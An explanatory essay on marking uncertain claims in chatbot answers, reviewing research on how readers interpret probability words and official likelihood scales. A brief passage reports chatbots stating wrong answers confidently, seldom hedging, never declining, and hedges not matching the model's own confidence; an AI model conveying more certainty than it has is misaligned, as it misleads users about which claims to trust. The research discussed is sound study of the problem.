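# Marking Uncertain Claims Inside AI-Written Text, and How Readers Understand the Marks

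## What it means to mark an uncertain claim

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text. Most of what they write is right, but the errors tend to read as smoothly as the rest. One proposed remedy is for the system to mark the claims that are more likely to be wrong with a word, number, tag or colour, so that readers know where to be careful. A claim here is the smallest piece of text that can be true or false by itself.

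Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a few facts about Paraguay and gets this:

> Paraguay is a landlocked country. Its capital is Asunción, its currency is the guaraní, and its largest neighbour is Brazil. It has a population of 6.1 million.

That makes five claims, and four of them are safe. The doubtful one, the population figure, comes from an example in the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave. Paraguay's 2022 census counted 6,109,644 people, while Worldometer's estimate for January 2025, derived from United Nations data, is 6,972,807. OpenAI classes the census answer as a violation because the knowledge is likely out of date. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since countries do not normally grow by a seventh in under three years, and the two sources presumably also differ in method. Whatever the explanation, the sentence gives readers no sign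 that the 6.1 million figure is uncertain.

Chatbots make errors of this kind in practice. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it. Telling readers that such answers are "mostly reliable" helps them little, because it doesn't show them which sentence to doubt.

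### Five ways to mark one claim

Here is the last sentence of the Paraguay answer again, with five different marks. The 60% is an invented figure.

| Form of mark | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Probability word | It probably has a population of 6.1 million. |
| First-person hedge | I'm not sure, but it has a population of 6.1 million. |
| Percentage | It has a population of 6.1 million (confidence: 60%). |
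| Colour | The original sentence, on a red background; the other sentences stay plain. |
| Note on what to check | It has a population of 6.1 million. (This is the 2022 census count. Estimates from UN data are closer to 7 million, so check which figure you need.) |

Researchers and companies have tried all of these. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes early work by Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to write out probabilities such as "61%", and by Tian and colleagues, who prompted a model for both scores and phrases like "highly likely". Under OpenAI's rules, its assistant should use conversational language ("I think", "It might be") and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) shaded each word of an answer in red, using darker shades for words to which the model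 had given a lower probability. Readers could hover over a word for the exact value, or set a cut-off below which the shading disappeared. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that resembles the note, giving the reader a reason for each doubt and some options for dealing with it.

The forms differ in whether they convey the degree of doubt, as a percentage does, or the reason for it, as the note in the table does. A phrase like "if my information is up to date", another of OpenAI's suggestions, includes a reason in the hedge. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) ranked nine ways of expressing uncertainty by how precisely each can convey its size. A full probability distribution is first, qualifying words such as "probably" are fifth, and a bare admission that one might be wrong is seventh.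 Saying nothing at all is eighth, just above flatly denying that any uncertainty exists. By that ordering, "I'm not sure, but" is a vaguer mark than "probably". Colour has no fixed place on the list, because its precision depends on how many shades a reader can tell apart.

Putting "about" or "around" before a number is common, but it marks only that the number is imprecise. OpenAI's assistant should round numbers it is uncertain about and add one of these words. "About 6.1 million" would be a poor way to mark a figure that might simply be wrong, because most people would take it to allow for 6.05 or 6.2 million, and hardly anyone would take it to allow for 7 million.

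### What does not count as a mark

Most chatbots already have a standing disclaimer near the text box warning that the system can make mistakes. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's version as "independent of model responses". Because the same warning appears whether an answer is right or wrong, it doesn't help the reader judge a particular claim, such as a figure for Paraguay's population.

A score for the whole answer varies from answer to answer, but it doesn't show which claims are uncertain. Its meaning is also unclear. If the four safe claims are certain and the population figure is 60% likely to be right, the chance that the entire answer is correct is 60%, but the expected share of correct claims is 92%. Both numbers are fair summaries, but a reader couldn't tell from either that the population figure needs checking and Asunción doesn't. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that a single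 response often contains several facts and reasoning steps with different levels of uncertainty. They compared a whole-answer score with separate scores for each reasoning step and with shaded words.

It is less clear whether source links count as marks. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) treats confidence indicators and sources as two separate kinds of signal, and the Paraguay answer shows why. A link to the 2022 census would support "6.1 million", but the reader could still come away with the wrong idea of how many people live there now. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. A link lets readers examine the evidence, but they have to do so themselves. Some wordings are borderline, such as "Wikipedia says...", which names a source and, for many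 people, also suggests that the speaker is less committed to the claim. Attribution counts as a mark when it comes with a signal that the claim may be wrong.

A refusal to answer contains no claim to mark. OpenAI considers "I think" suitable when the assistant has a leading guess with a decent likelihood of being wrong, and "I don't know" suitable when it has no leading guess. One example is an MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a computer calculates from a piece of text and that nobody can guess. Replying "I believe it's" and giving a wrong hash counts as a violation despite the hedge. It is better for the assistant to say it doesn't know and recommend a tool. OpenAI also ranks the outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Hedging a wrong answer is therefore better than stating it confidently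 but still worse than not answering, and a right answer ranks lower when it is hedged.

### A chance in the world and a doubt about a claim

The words that mark uncertain claims can also describe chance events. "Rain is likely" describes the weather, while "This date may be wrong" describes how reliable a statement is. Psychologists call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory, from the Latin for dice, and the second epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge.

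Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with two questions: whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, and whether a fair coin will land heads at least once in two flips. Someone unsure about the rivers lacks information that already exists, while the coin question depends on flips that haven't happened yet. English speakers seem to use different phrases for the two kinds of uncertainty. "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer" and "there is a 75% chance of heads" both sound natural, but swapping the phrases makes both sentences slightly odd. Ülkümen and colleagues found the same tendency in *New York Times* articles from 2008 and 2009, and showed that listeners draw different conclusions about a speaker's reasoning depending on which kind of phrase the speaker uses. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) had earlier listed "sure" and "confident"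 as typical words for missing knowledge, and "chance" and "probability" for randomness.

You can't tell from a probability alone whether an event has yet to happen or has already happened with an unknown outcome. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a coin that someone has flipped and covered before anyone could see it. The probability of heads is still one half, as it was before the flip, even though the outcome is now fixed and merely unknown.

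Many ordinary sentences allow both readings. Suppose the chatbot adds to its answer, "It will probably rain in Asunción tomorrow." The forecast may give a 70% chance of rain, which the system has reported correctly. In that case a dry day would not show that the system had made a mistake, and it makes sense to pack an umbrella. Or the forecast may predict rain with certainty, but the system's copy may be two days old, so it makes sense to look at a newer one. "Probably" is a mark only on this second reading. A writer who wants to convey both has to state both, as in "The forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, but that forecast may be old."

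OpenAI's guideline on expressing uncertainty does not distinguish between a model's lack of knowledge and real chance. Its list of causes includes gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information and predictions of future states, and "might" could express any of them. The distinction matters most in a text with many real probabilities, such as a page about a drug's side effects.

### From confidence to action

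A model's confidence is the probability, by some stated measure, that it assigns to its own claim being right. Talk of a system's "doubt" need not imply that it feels anything. A mark is useful only if this probability is turned into a signal, the reader forms a belief from the signal, and the reader acts on that belief. Van der Bles and colleagues organise the subject in a similar way, borrowing Harold Lasswell's model of communication: who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. For language models, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) names the first three stages, the probability, the signal and the belief, in its title.

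Marking can fail at the first step, which is the system's own confidence. If the system is 99% confident in "6.1 million" because the census figure appeared often in its training text, no rule for choosing marks will flag the claim as uncertain.

A text can also sound more or less sure than the model's confidence warrants. Agreement between the two is called faithfulness, and models do not achieve it automatically. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cites Yona and colleagues (2024) for the finding that models' hedges do not reliably match their internal confidence. Often the models did not hedge at all. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses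 and never declined to answer. Those models are long out of date, but the test shows how poorly a chatbot's tone can match its accuracy.

One way to repair this link is to make the wording a separate step. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model the sentences of an answer with a confidence level for each, a first rewrite that puts those levels into words, and a list of expressions for each range of confidence. The model is asked to polish the prose and remove repetition while keeping each sentence's confidence level the same. These goals can conflict, because a reader who sees "probably" in one sentence and "I believe" in the next may think the confidence has changed when the wording was varied only for style.

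A mark's effect also depends on the reader. Augenstein's study, which combined interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, found that people's interpretations of "AI confidence" are diverse and ambiguous. A reader who understands a mark still has to act on it, and as Mei and colleagues write, "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it." They asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in long AI-written texts. The highlights ranged from single words to whole paragraphs, and some concerned the relation between two sentences. For example, one participant wondered how an object observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968, a problem that a mark on either sentence alone would not have shown.

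The right action depends on what the reader wants. Someone ordering vaccines for the country can't accept the figure of 6.1 million without checking it, though someone settling a pub argument can. OpenAI likewise says its assistant should voice a doubt if it would, or should, change what the user does, and should take more care as the stakes rise.

Marking uncertain claims depends on two easily confused properties of model confidence, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Ulmer and colleagues explain it with a confidence of 0.45: answers given that number should be correct 45 times out of 100. Calibration applies only to a large set of claims, because a single claim, such as that Paraguay's population is 6.1 million, is either true or false. Discrimination is how well the numbers separate true claims from false ones. A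 system that gives 80% to everything it writes, and is right 80% of the time, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its numbers are useless for deciding which sentence to colour red. Another system might give 95% to every true claim and 90% to every false one. Its percentages would mislead anyone who took them literally, but colouring every claim below 93% would catch every error. Percentages shown to readers therefore need good calibration, while an on-or-off mark can work with just discrimination and a well-chosen cut-off.

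### The case for marking

At least two leading companies have written some version of marking into their rules. OpenAI has its guideline, and the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. These are statements of intent. The argument behind them is that the system often has information about which of its claims are shaky, the reader lacks that information, and a mark can easily pass it on. This argument rests on five premises.

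1. *Readers understand the mark.* Someone who sees "probably", or 60%, or a red background, comes away with roughly the intended degree of doubt, and takes it as doubt about the claim.

2. *The mark tracks error.* Marked claims turn out to be wrong clearly more often than unmarked ones, and where the mark includes a number, the number is about right.

3. *Readers act better because of it.* They catch more of the wrong claims, by checking or rejecting them, without throwing out too many of the right ones. This does not follow from understanding alone. A reader can grasp a mark perfectly and ignore it, or misjudge its strength and still look the figure up.

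4. *Marks stay few enough to be worth heeding, and the unmarked text does not gain trust it has not earned.* If the population figure carries a mark, a reader may conclude that the system has vouched for the capital, the currency and the rest.

5. *Marking beats the alternatives.* The system could check the claim, leave it out or decline to answer. In OpenAI's Paraguay example the model answer contains no hedge like "I think" or "probably". The assistant searches the web first, then gives the newer estimate together with its date and its source.

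## What readers take a probability word to mean

The case for marking assumes that readers understand the marks. Psychologists have tested this for probability words since the 1960s, usually by asking people what percentage a word stands for. For most common words, the average answers are similar across studies. Individual readers agree far less. Two people can easily differ by 30 percentage points on the same word, and their answers change with the topic of the sentence.

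### Stable averages, scattered readers

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, collected numerical probabilities for 41 words and phrases from 188 people. "Quite likely" averaged 79%, and "quite unlikely" averaged 11% rather than the 21% that symmetry would predict. By these averages, changing "quite likely to be wrong" to "quite unlikely to be right" lowers the implied chance that a claim is right from 21% to 11%.

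Many researchers repeated the exercise. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, cite Beyth-Marom's *How Probable Is Probable?* (1982) among the early works showing that people are imprecise, and inconsistent with one another, when they turn words into numbers. But Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compared 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, covering 52 expressions, and found that the averages for most expressions varied only modestly. They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. Lichtenstein and Newman's average for "likely" was 72%, 28 points short of certainty, so "very likely" should mean about 86%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which pools human averages from earlier studies, gives 85% for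 "very likely", 68% for "probable" and 21% for "not likely".

In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) pooled results from 21 articles, dated 1967 to 2018, in a meta-analysis. Their averages for 35 expressions run fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. Mosteller and Youtz had "impossible" at 1%, but since nobody can answer below zero, a few unusually high answers are enough to raise the average. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The six exceptions, among them "remote" and "reasonably certain", may not reflect real agreement, because only four studies covered each of them, against 18 for "likely" and 22 for "possible", and a real disagreement is easy to miss with so few studies.

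An average doesn't show how much readers differ in what they take a word to mean. *22 Words of estimative probability*, by Collins, describes a survey of 1,700 people by Michael Mauboussin's team. The middle 90% of answers ran from 55% to 90% for "likely" and from 20% to 80% for "real possibility". The table gives some averages alongside the spread of answers. Its lower rows come from an experiment with 301 British residents in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025). The standard deviation in those rows measures how far answers typically fell from the average.

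| Word or phrase | Average | Spread of answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 72% | 90% of answers between 55% and 90% | Average from Lichtenstein and Newman, spread from Collins |
| Possible | 42% | 17% to 89% | Ulmer and colleagues |
| Unlikely | 19% | Standard deviation 13 points | Juanchich and colleagues |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | Standard deviation 11 points | Juanchich and colleagues |
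| A small possibility | 15% | Standard deviation 9 points | Juanchich and colleagues |
| A small probability | 15% | Standard deviation 8 points | Juanchich and colleagues |

People disagree more about "possible" than about any other common probability word. Mosteller and Youtz singled it out in 1990 because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report that people's answers fall into two clusters, one near zero and one near 50%, so an average of around 40% describes hardly anyone. The 19 language models they tested also disagreed most about this word. The two clusters may arise because some readers take "possible" to mean that nobody can rule the thing out, while others take it to mean that it may well be so.

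 Either way, "it is possible that this figure is out of date" is a poor mark.

Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports a recent and much larger set of answers, from an online quiz. More than 5,000 people put numbers on phrases and judged which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability. Estimates for "realistic possibility" varied most, although British intelligence analysts officially define it as 40–50%. People split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more probable. Country and age explained very little of the variation. For a given phrase, an American's estimate was about 1.03 times a Briton's, so a writer can't fix the problem by tailoring words to a nationality. More than half of the estimates were multiples of ten, so a gap of a point or two between averages means little.

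Readers agree much more on the order of probability words than on the numbers they stand for. Nobody in Kucharski's quiz ranked "almost no chance" above "will happen". Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in a fairly stable order but gave them quite different numbers. In the terms used for model confidence, words preserve much of a signal's discrimination but lose much of its calibration. A reader who sees "very likely" on one claim and "unlikely" on another will know which to check first, but may badly misjudge how often each kind of claim is wrong. Near the middle of the scale, as with "could" and "might", even the order is unreliable.

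A single reader also takes a probability word to mean a range of probabilities, often a wide one. Researchers measure this range by asking how well each number from 0 to 100% fits the word. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reports that for some physicians "possible" covered 63 percentage points, and that a person's vocabulary includes, on average, no more than ten probability terms. Van der Bles and colleagues note that several reviews found that individuals interpret a word consistently each time they encounter it, but that other studies dispute this because the same person may read a word differently in a different context.

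### How the event changes the word

The number people take a probability word to mean depends partly on what they believe about the event's base rate, which is how often it generally happens. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, illustrate a 1986 finding by Wallsten and colleagues with the weather: people take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher number in London than in Madrid. This can be sensible, because readers combine the forecast with what they know about the two cities.

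Giving the number doesn't remove the effect entirely. In an experiment by Windschitl and Weber (1999), which Patt and Schrag also describe, one group learned that a traveller to Calcutta had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria, and another group learned the same about a traveller to Honolulu. When they put the risk into words, the Calcutta group leaned towards phrases like "somewhat unlikely" and the Honolulu group towards "quite unlikely". When asked later for the original figure, the Calcutta group remembered higher numbers, although everyone had seen 30%.

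The severity of an event also affects how people use and interpret probability words. Patt and Schrag surveyed 152 science students. Half played a Boston television forecaster and had to describe a 10% chance in words. The other half played viewers who heard that an event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and had to choose a range of numbers. In each group, some students were given a devastating hurricane and others early snow flurries. The forecasters chose stronger words for the hurricane. The viewers, however, interpreted the same phrase as a lower probability when it described the hurricane, most often choosing 1–10%, compared with 10–33% for the snow.

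Patt and Schrag find this partly reassuring. If forecasters exaggerate serious risks and viewers discount the exaggeration, viewers still understand a 10% chance as roughly 10%. But an official likelihood scale requires writers to choose words by probability alone, and a program that converts confidence scores into words would do the same. Readers then discount an exaggeration that isn't there. Suppose the hurricane would cost $10 million and the snow $10,000, each with a 10% chance. If readers take the chances to be 5% and 15%, they underestimate the expected loss from the hurricane by $500,000 and overestimate that from the snow by only $500, so the errors don't cancel out.

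The experiment doesn't separate severity from rarity, because viewers may think that hurricanes reach Boston less often than early snow does. Weber and Hilton (1990) tried to separate the two effects by asking people what number a doctor had in mind when using phrases such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. At first, people gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions. Once they learned that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity and then fell for the life-threatening ones. So severity has some effect of its own, but its direction varies, and a writer would struggle to correct for it with a simple rule.

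The evidence is mixed on whether readers' own beliefs affect how they interpret probability words. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, cite two studies by Budescu and colleagues in which people who believed more strongly in climate change read climate predictions as more probable. In their own test with 196 American workers and 198 British students, Juanchich and colleagues found no such relationship for environmental values, belief in climate change or scepticism about the science. The paper reports a p-value of .040 for one interaction among the students, but the test statistic printed beside it, 1.23, would give about .27. The test could have missed an effect because most participants accepted climate change, or because each page had a button that showed the official meaning of the words.

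Most of these experiments concern events, such as rain or illness, whereas a mark concerns a claim. Belem and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues summarise, came closer to testing marks by comparing how readers interpreted the same expression when it was attached to statements they believed true or false. Language models gave the expression a higher probability when they treated the statement as true, and people did the same to a lesser degree. Someone who already thinks Paraguay has seven million inhabitants would presumably take "probably 6.1 million" to express a lower probability than someone with no idea of the population would.

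### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw attention to opposite outcomes. "There is a small chance of flooding" makes people think about a flood, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think about there being no flood. Psychologists call this directionality, and describe the first phrase as positive and the second as negative.

Sentence completion is an easy way to detect a probability phrase's direction, which is whether it leads readers to think of reasons for or against an event. In an experiment with 301 people, Juanchich and colleagues offered two endings for "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because...", one saying the area was close to the river and the other that it was far away. With "unlikely", 91% chose the reason against a flood, compared with 21% for "there is a small possibility". A second experiment, with 481 people,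 produced 97% and 20%. In that experiment "unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability than "there is a small possibility", 24% against 19%, so the difference in direction can't be a by-product of "unlikely" conveying a lower probability.

The choice between negative phrases, such as "unlikely", and positive ones, such as "a small probability", also affects decisions. In the 2020 study, Juanchich and colleagues had 55 people play a landslide expert and decide 48 times whether to evacuate an area, based on forecasts that used one kind of phrase or the other. Positive phrases led to more evacuations. With positive phrases, players failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% with negative ones, but they ordered needless evacuations in 31%, compared with 17%. They made more wrong decisions in total with positive phrases, 37% against 28%, but still earned more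 points.

The scoring explains why. Players gained 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for a needless one. If they stayed, they lost 50 when the landslide came and scored nothing when it didn't. If p is the chance of a landslide, evacuating is worth 20p − 5(1 − p) on average and staying is worth −50p, so evacuating is better whenever p exceeds one in fifteen, or about 7%. The real chances were 1%, 10%, 33% and 66%, so players should have evacuated at every level but the lowest, and any wording that encouraged them to leave was likely to help. With a heavier penalty for false alarms, the negative phrases could have led to better scores. The experiment shows that direction changes what people do, but whether the change is an improvement depends on the payoffs.

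The same participants rated the negative phrases as more useful for deciding. But when they imagined a community that had stayed in place because of a forecast and was then hit by a landslide, they trusted the forecaster more and blamed the forecaster less if the forecast had used a positive phrase. This may be because a positive phrase such as "a small probability" still sounds like a warning after a disaster.

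In the 2025 paper, Juanchich and colleagues tested whether direction also changes how well supported a statement seems. Across eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants, people inferred less scientific agreement from negative phrases than from positive ones. In the second experiment, participants imagined a scientist speaking in a televised discussion about a rise in temperature. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% of participants thought the speaker disagreed with the other scientists and 22% thought the speaker agreed. When the scientist called it "a small possibility", 22% thought the speaker disagreed and 47% thought the speaker agreed. This may be partly because people use negative phrases to contradict. In earlier work, speakers more often described a 30% chance as "unlikely" when someone else had just said 50%, and as "a chance" when someone had just said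 10%.

The fifth experiment compared four ways the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, could describe the same prospect of 3°C of warming. Participants estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree. Their average estimates were 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability", 62 for "a 10–33% probability" and 40 for a statement that warming would "likely" not reach 3°C. The numerical version also resembled the positive phrase, "a small probability", in drawing attention to the warming happening, which 79% of its readers focused on, compared with 34% for "unlikely". Participants' concern hardly differed between the four versions.

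The wording clearly matters, but "agreement" may not mean the same thing in each case, and some of the apparent loss of consensus may be the readers' own disagreement. Someone who expects severe warming may think that scientists would reject the statement that 3°C is unlikely because it sounds too optimistic. The sixth experiment gives some support to this reading. The effect on perceived agreement was larger when the projected warming was below what participants expected, and not significant when the projection came from a high-emissions scenario. In the third experiment, too, the effect was very large for a rise in temperature but small for a fall in rainfall.

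Marks also differ in whether they emphasize that a claim could be right or that it could be wrong. "This figure is probably right" and "this figure may be wrong" could both describe a claim with an 80% chance of being correct, but the positive phrase encourages readers to accept the claim and the negative one encourages them to check it. Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for low-probability outcomes that evidence supports, but accept negative phrases for claims that readers can safely put aside. By the same reasoning, a mark meant to prompt checking should probably name the error ("may be wrong"), although this makes the claim seem less well supported. This recommendation is an inference, because none of these experiments tested marks in AI-written text.

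When a claim includes a number, a probability word may also affect where readers think that number falls in the range of possible values. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, asked people which outcomes fit a word, instead of which probability. As the title suggests, people attach "possible" to the highest values in a range. A reader told that Paraguay "possibly" has 6.1 million people might take that as an upper limit, even though the figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

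### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Readers and writers mostly don't seem to notice when they understand a probability word differently, so they don't know to ask. According to Vogel and colleagues, a 1988 study by Brun and Teigen found that most people are unaware that probability words are ambiguous and that other people interpret them differently. Dhami and Mandel suggest that senders and receivers may not notice their misunderstandings, because people's sense of whether communication has succeeded is unrelated to whether it has. But their source is a study by Holtgraves (2021) of how people recognise speech acts, such as requests or apologies, in digital messages. That study makes the suggestion plausible for probability words but didn't test it on them.

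Misunderstandings of probability words can be expected to persist because they are hard to notice. If a writer uses "likely" to mean 60% and a reader takes it to mean 85%, only a long record of how often such claims turned out to be true would reveal the difference, and hardly anyone keeps one. A chatbot's readers are no better placed to notice it, and they seldom have reason to mention what number they had in mind.

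### Why people still choose words

Most people still prefer to use words when they tell others how likely something is. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of the US National Weather Service's tweets in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. But several studies found that people tend to prefer numbers when they receive a probability. Readers receive the marks in a text, so this pattern counts in favour of numbers.

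Senders' reasons for using probability words instead of numbers vary in quality. Words are easier to produce. Some senders believe that readers can't handle numbers, but Dhami and Mandel consider this largely mistaken, because people who are weaker at arithmetic also have more trouble telling probability words apart. Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982 that senders prefer words because a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong, which is no advantage for an AI system whose developers want to hold it to account.

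A better defence of probability words is that vagueness can be honest. "60%" suggests that the speaker has grounds for preferring it to 50% or 70%, and often the speaker has none. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people can rarely compute precise probabilities, and that words let them convey roughly how confident they are. Dhami and Mandel report that people are more likely to use words when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and numbers when it comes from variation in outcomes. Marks concern a lack of knowledge, so on this view words are the natural choice for them. The argument is weaker for a system that starts from a numerical confidence score, unless the score is so rough that printing it would mislead readers.

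A range such as "50–70%" can also express imprecision, and it shows how much there is. But readers interpret ranges differently too. Some take every value inside as equally probable, some favour the middle, and some treat one end as the real answer. Dhami and Mandel cite Mislavsky and Gaertig (2021), who found that people combine verbal forecasts differently from numeric ones. When two forecasts were both 60%, people tended to stay near 60%, but when both were "likely", they tended to conclude "very likely". An answer that uses "probably" twice to support the same conclusion could therefore leave a reader more confident than either use warrants. Dhami and Mandel accept that words work well in most everyday conversation. For consequential decisions, they favour precise numbers, or ranges where a precise number would misrepresent what anyone knows.

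## Whether official likelihood scales fix the meaning

If readers don't share a meaning for "likely", an organisation can try to give them one. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists do this with a likelihood scale, an official list that gives a numerical range for each of several probability words. Writers choose words from the list, and readers can look them up. In experiments, however, most readers don't look them up, and the scale has little effect on their estimates unless the sentence itself includes the numbers.

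### A "serious possibility" in 1951

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote in an estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed on the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because the planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

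Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried to assign numbers to 11 phrases, but gave up because neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Kent kept "possible" off the scale, reserving it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds an analyst could not estimate, and analysts were no longer to write "serious possibility".

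"Serious possibility" was an especially bad choice of phrase. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on such phrases, and counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers lay within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" met that threshold, with 90% of analysts and 86% of policy officers in range, but "serious possibility" reached only 49% and 55%. So professionals already agreed fairly well on some words before anyone had defined them. Even then, the policy officers who read the estimates tended to give lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers.

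Kent never got the scale adopted. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. Kent disagreed but admitted that the poets had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too. Even if a writer chooses "probable" carefully, a reader who doesn't think in odds will miss the intended meaning.

### Three scales in use today

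The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets out their official scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The IPCC's scale dates from 2010, and De Pryck and Hulme note in *Uncertainty* (2022) that the panel used the same guidance for its fifth and sixth assessment reports. Forensic scientists, tax advisers and medical guideline panels have their own scales.

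| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK intelligence (yardstick) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
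| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Official scales can describe the same probability differently. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. Someone who reads all three kinds of report would have to remember which scale each one uses.

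The scales also handle boundaries differently. The American bands share their endpoints, so a chance of exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely", which hardly matters in practice. The British bands have gaps, so no term covers a 78% chance. No term covers an even chance either, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. Most of the British figures are approximate, so an analyst can presumably round to the nearest band.

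The IPCC's bands overlap far more. A finding with a 99.5% chance of being right counts as "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain", and an author may correctly use any of the three. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that this isn't intuitive. A reader who sees "likely" will tend to assume that the author had a reason not to write "very likely", and so take it to mean no more than about 90%.

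Writers may not use a scale even when they have one. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's memory, and the same writer says that analysts use "likely" and "unlikely" all the time. Both are ICD 203 words, but a reader can't tell whether an analyst chose "likely" for its official range or out of habit.

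A fixed vocabulary also leads people to argue about when to use it. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports sentence by sentence, and De Pryck and Hulme describe such arguments at the 2021 meeting. Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to "dominant" because it was not an IPCC-calibrated word. Germany's delegate asked why the IPCC authors had called a trend "virtually certain" instead of stating it as a fact.

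### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

All three organisations also rate the quality of the evidence. They call this rating "confidence", whereas a model's confidence is a probability. A fair coin landing heads and a rumour about a foreign leader's health being true might both have a 50% probability, but one good source could settle the rumour, while nothing learned before the flip would change the coin's odds. A decision-maker may therefore want to wait for more information about the rumour, but has no reason to do so for the coin. Van der Bles and colleagues make a similar distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty.

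British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. IPCC authors use five confidence levels, which rise with the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers had been confusing the two.

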